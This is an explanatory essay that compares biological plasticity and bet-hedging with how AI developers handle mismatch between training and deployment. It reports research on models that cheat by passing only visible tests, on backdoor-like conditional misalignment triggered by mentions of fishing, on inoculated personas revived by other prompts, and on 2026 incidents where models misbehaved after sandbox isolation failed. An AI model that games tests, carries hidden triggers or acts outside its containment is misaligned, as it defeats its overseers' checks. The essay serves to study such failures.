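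Draghi (2023), in *Bet-hedging via dispersal aids the evolution of plastic responses to unreliable cues*, calculated how reliable a shared cue must be for selection to favour plasticity. In this model, the best value of a trait is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. A generalist stays at 0, one unit from the best value in either environment. A plastic organism has the best value when its cue is right and is two units off when the cue is wrong. Log fitness falls with the square of the distance from the best value, so a wrong forecast does four times as much harm as staying at 0. Plasticity is therefore favoured only if the cue is right more than 75 per cent of the time. Draghi contrasts this with models in which individuals err separately, where any accuracy above 50 per cent is enough.

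A partial response avoids the problem. If a cue is right with probability c, the best response is 2c − 1 times the full one, so when a cue is right 70 per cent of the time, the best response is 0.4 of the full one. This is the earlier rule for weighting a cue, since 2c − 1 is the cue's validity when the two environments are equally common. Dispersal also helps, because relatives in different places don't all fail together. In Draghi's simulations, plasticity evolved faster with dispersal, and lineages were less likely to lose it when cues became less reliable.

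### Do varied models or abstention help?

Copies of one AI model resemble a generation that relies on a single shared cue, because they have the same weights and therefore the same outdated facts. But the biological argument depends on losses compounding across generations. A lineage that loses nine-tenths of its members has only a tenth as many parents for the next generation. Giving a million people the wrong name for a film has no such compounding effect, so they are no worse off if they all get it on the same day.

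Shared errors matter more when people rely on a second opinion. An applicant wrongly rejected by one firm's software can apply elsewhere, but that doesn't help if every firm uses the same software. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent judgements would. *Monoculture Robust Learning (2026)* summarises this work and findings that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. Decision-makers may therefore be able to vary their models somewhat without losing average accuracy.

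Current language models are less varied than their number suggests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

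*The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers later became known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, although each model came from a different company. If the correlation is 0.78 and the errors are equally large, averaging the three forecasts removes about 15 per cent of the error variance, compared with 67 per cent if the errors are independent. These correlations probably overstate what the models have in common, because an event that surprises everybody gives even ideal forecasters the same error. The Colombian test avoids this problem because its questions had settled answers.

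Models from different companies probably make similar mistakes because they share training data, so buying from several companies is a weak form of diversified hedging. Another approach, based on the seeds, is to have copies of a model consult different local records. The copies will then make some of their mistakes independently, even with identical weights, but this advantage disappears if they all use the same search engine.

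Abstention is closer to conservative hedging. A model that declines a question because the expected penalty for a wrong answer is too high is choosing the option with the better expected outcome. Developers hedge if they require more confidence than that before the model answers, because the same mistake repeated everywhere would do disproportionate harm. The SimpleQA scores of OpenAI's two models showed that abstention can prevent many errors while losing few correct answers. It doesn't help when a model confidently states an outdated fact. Asking several models and declining when they disagree would miss the many cases in which they agree on the same wrong answer.

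### Training under varied conditions

Hedging limits the harm from a wrong forecast. An organism might instead develop in a way that suits conditions its lineage has never met. In *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015) simulated gene networks that build insect-like creatures from four parts, such as front wings and antennae. Each part has two useful forms, giving a family of 16 creatures. Selection favoured three of them in turn over 24 million generations. The researchers then looked at what the evolved networks tended to build from random starting points.

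| Selection changed its target about every | Creatures the networks tended to build |
|---|---|
| 2 generations | One compromise that matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 generations | All three targets and three new members of the family |
| 2 million generations | The first two targets |
| 4 million generations | The first target only |

Moderate switching thus let the networks remember past environments but generalise only to a limited extent, and they still built the old targets most readily. No rate of switching was enough on its own to produce all 16 creatures. Networks built them all only when selection also penalised each connection between genes, which favoured simple networks. Too large a penalty stopped them from learning anything.

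With moderate switching and no penalty, the networks' fit to unseen members of the family improved at first and then got worse, while their fit to the three targets kept improving. Machine-learning researchers call this *overfitting*. Adding random noise to the targets delayed it but didn't prevent it.

The rates don't transfer directly to AI. The simulated creatures had no cue to tell them which environment they were in, so a compromise was the best they could do when targets changed quickly. A language model can usually tell from the prompt whether it should write code or a poem, and developers routinely mix such tasks together in training. The family was also unusually regular, because every new creature was a new combination of familiar parts. Training under varied conditions is most promising where deployment also combines familiar parts in new ways.

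Robot engineers use a method called *domain randomisation*, in which they vary the simulated conditions during training. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to handle a Rubik's cube, changing properties such as friction and the size of the cube, and widening the range as the hand improved. The real hand then solved cubes that needed 15 turns in 60 per cent of attempts, and the hardest scrambles in 20 per cent. Training took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, which shows how much practice varied conditions can require. The method also works only if the engineers vary the property that turns out to be different in reality.

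Developers of language-model agents can vary the tasks, tools and simulated users in training, but unlike the CoinRun researchers, they seldom know in advance which feature to vary. For example, after safety training that consisted mostly of conversations, a model that had learned to cheat still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

Mixed training can even teach a model to behave well in some settings and badly in others. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a harmful or hostile answer when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile when the question mentioned a fishing trip. Including the harmless recipes had made the problem harder to find,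 because only the poisonous ones contained fish.

### Keeping the forecast up to date

An animal with reversible plasticity can replace an old forecast with a recent observation, which hedging and variety can't do. The simplest AI counterpart is *retrieval*, in which software finds relevant documents and puts them in the model's prompt. This cuts the lag from months to minutes for whatever the documents cover.

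On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered about 38 per cent of questions correctly from memory, while OpenAI reported in 2025 that a version with web search got 90 per cent right. Most of those facts were not new, so the improvement shows how well retrieval fills gaps in a model's knowledge, and only indirectly how well it handles change. Like other in-context learning, retrieval may also leave old habits in place, and may rely on content that is wrong or malicious.

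*Continual training* updates the weights with recent data, much as adaptive tracking changes a population's genes. Li and colleagues found that on general web text, continual training with some old data mixed in and a carefully adjusted learning rate performed about as well as retraining from scratch, and used 2.6 times less computation. The drawbacks are forgetting and, over long enough periods, loss of plasticity.

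How often developers should update a model depends on how persistent conditions are. Suppose that preparing a model takes three months and that conditions have a persistence of 0.97 a month. If developers release a new model every six months, the correlation between the training data and current conditions falls from 0.91 at each release to 0.76 just before the next one. If they release one every year, it falls to 0.63. If persistence is 0.999 a month, as it might be for mathematics, the correlation is still 0.985 after 15 months of preparation and use, so there's little reason to update more often.

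*Test-time training* changes a model's weights for a single task and then restores them. In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues tested it on ARC, a set of puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. For each puzzle, they generated variations of the examples and briefly trained the model on them. This made an eight-billion-parameter model up to six times as accurate as a comparable model with ordinary fine-tuning, and it solved 53 per cent of the public validation puzzles. Test-time training therefore suits unfamiliar tasks that come with examples. It can't supply a new tax rate that isn't in the prompt, and it adds computation and delay to every task.

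### Telling a model that a behaviour belongs to training

Nobody can tell a water flea that the smell of midge in a laboratory tank doesn't predict midges in the pond, but developers can do something similar for a language model with *inoculation prompting*. They add an instruction asking for an unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, and leave it out when people use the model. The model can then learn to misbehave when told to, rather than in general.

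Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on programming solutions that all cheated by passing only the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct solutions more often after training than before. The model could still learn to write valid code from the cheating examples.

In a second experiment, they used restaurant reviews in which those mentioning ambience had high ratings during training and low ones during testing. When they added an instruction to rate such reviews more highly, only during training, the model kept most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost to the false cue. This directly addresses cues that work only in training, such as the textures in Park and colleagues' digit experiment, but developers have to know what the false cue is.

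Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When they stated in the training prompts that the model always spoke Spanish, it later answered in English and still often used capitals. They suggest the instruction makes Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In an experiment on a smaller model, an instruction that depended on an invented fact worked only after the researchers had taught the model that fact, which supports this explanation.

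Choosing the instruction is hard. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to prevent it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But in a test on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective. According to Anthropic's blog post about the work, training for longer sometimes weakened the protection.

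A more serious weakness, found in later tests, is that an inoculated model still has the unwanted behaviour, and prompts other than the inoculation prompt can bring it out. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, and inoculated it with a prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31 per cent of the time. When the inoculation prompt was restored, the rate for inoculated models was nearly 100 per cent. Instructions to be funny when role-playing, or *never* to adopt an unexpected character, also brought the persona back in some models.

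The models were responding too broadly to a cue, like the freshwater snails that defend themselves against harmless sunfish. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting (2026)* found that the prompts that revive a behaviour most strongly also produce the internal activity most similar to the training prompt's. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms (2026)* tried a variant that starts earlier in training and marks bad examples with an invented word. Prompts that only resembled the marked ones still increased misbehaviour.

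Most of these experiments trained models on answers written by people or by other models. Reinforcement learning uses a model's own answers, so Dubiński and colleagues also tested training on a model's own answers, using false answers to trivia questions. With the exact training prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6 per cent after training on another model's. Prompts with similar wording or the opposite meaning no longer had any visible effect. Training on its own answers did not substantially help Qwen3-32B, so the method isn't reliable.

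Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, combined inoculation with variety. They set aside a clean 5 per cent of the examples, which showed the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one, and paired them with many ordinary prompts. They repeated these examples to make up a quarter of training, and inoculated the rest. In all six combinations of model and behaviour tested, the resulting models showed less of the unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts than models given standard inoculation, and on average they kept more of the wanted behaviour. They still did worse on average than models trained entirely on clean examples, and still misbehaved when asked to.

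Mistaking a bad example for a clean one increased misbehaviour substantially, while inoculating a clean example did little harm. A developer who is unsure about an example should therefore inoculate it, for the same reason that a flea should grow armour even when the chance of larvae is somewhat below half.

### Bringing training, testing and use closer together

An animal whose body doesn't suit the place it is in may be able to move to one that suits it better. Developers can similarly reduce mismatch by restricting deployment to familiar conditions. They can also make training and testing more like deployment.

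*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment (2026)* describes a way to test a new model using real conversations with an earlier one. Developers remove identifying details, keep the opening of each conversation, and have the new model write the next reply. They look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common each kind will be. After release, they check these estimates by repeating the measurement on the new model's real conversations. Because the openings are real, they contain few signs that a model might use to recognise a test.

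Testing a new model on real conversations that people had with an older one gives a better forecast of its behaviour in deployment, but the conversations are still somewhat out of date. People will bring a more capable model tasks that nobody had tried before. Detecting rare failures also takes large samples. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, developers need to test about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

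Gradual release tests a model in the real environment while limiting the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model will handle 10 million conversations a day and fail badly in one of every 100,000. A full release would produce about 100 bad failures on the first day, and a release to 1 per cent of users would produce about one. Gradual release delays full deployment, and it reveals only failures that somebody notices. It also can't reveal problems that will appear only when the world has changed.

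Developers or their customers can also limit a model to conditions it was trained for. Driverless taxi companies do this by keeping their cars within areas they have mapped and tested. For an AI agent, the limit might be a list of permitted tools or a sealed network. Anthropic believes that its 2026 cybersecurity incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But the models behaved badly once that limit failed, which shows the weakness of relying on such limits.

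Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted behaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Training had a related gap, since it left out the tasks that rewarded a model for accepting failure. Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 with those tasks, but employees found the version without them much more usable. The more usable version did only slightly worse on alignment tests, and the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs.

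The later experiment with more of these tasks suggests how much the omission mattered. The released model and the copy that received the extra tasks both came from a midway copy that scored 5.2 for biased reasoning. The score fell to 4.1 in the released model and to 2.8 in the copy with the extra tasks, so the released model's training reduced the problem less than half as much. This is good evidence that adding a missing kind of situation to training can help, although the test scenarios were simulations, and nobody has shown that the improvement is as large on real systems.

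### Which response suits which problem?

In Botero and colleagues' model, each combination of predictability and timescale favours a single response. AI developers can combine several responses, so the table compares how much each one helps with a particular difficulty.

| Response | Low validity: the data misrepresent the world from the start | Low persistence: the world changes before or during use | Costly adjustment: later changes are slow, expensive or risky |
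|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge with varied models or abstention | Helps if the models' errors differ, or if the model can tell when it is unsure | Helps when nobody can predict the change | Good fit, because it needs no later change |
| Train under varied conditions | Good fit if developers vary the feature they have got wrong | Helps only if the new conditions resemble some of the variations | Good fit, because the expense comes before release |
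| Keep updating | Helps only if the new data are more representative | Best fit | Poor fit for repeated training; retrieval is easier to change |
| Inoculate during training | Good fit for a known fault in the data | No help | Good fit, though the unwanted behaviour can return |
| Match training and testing to use | Best fit | Helps only if developers repeat it as conditions change | Limiting use fits best, at the price of a less useful model |
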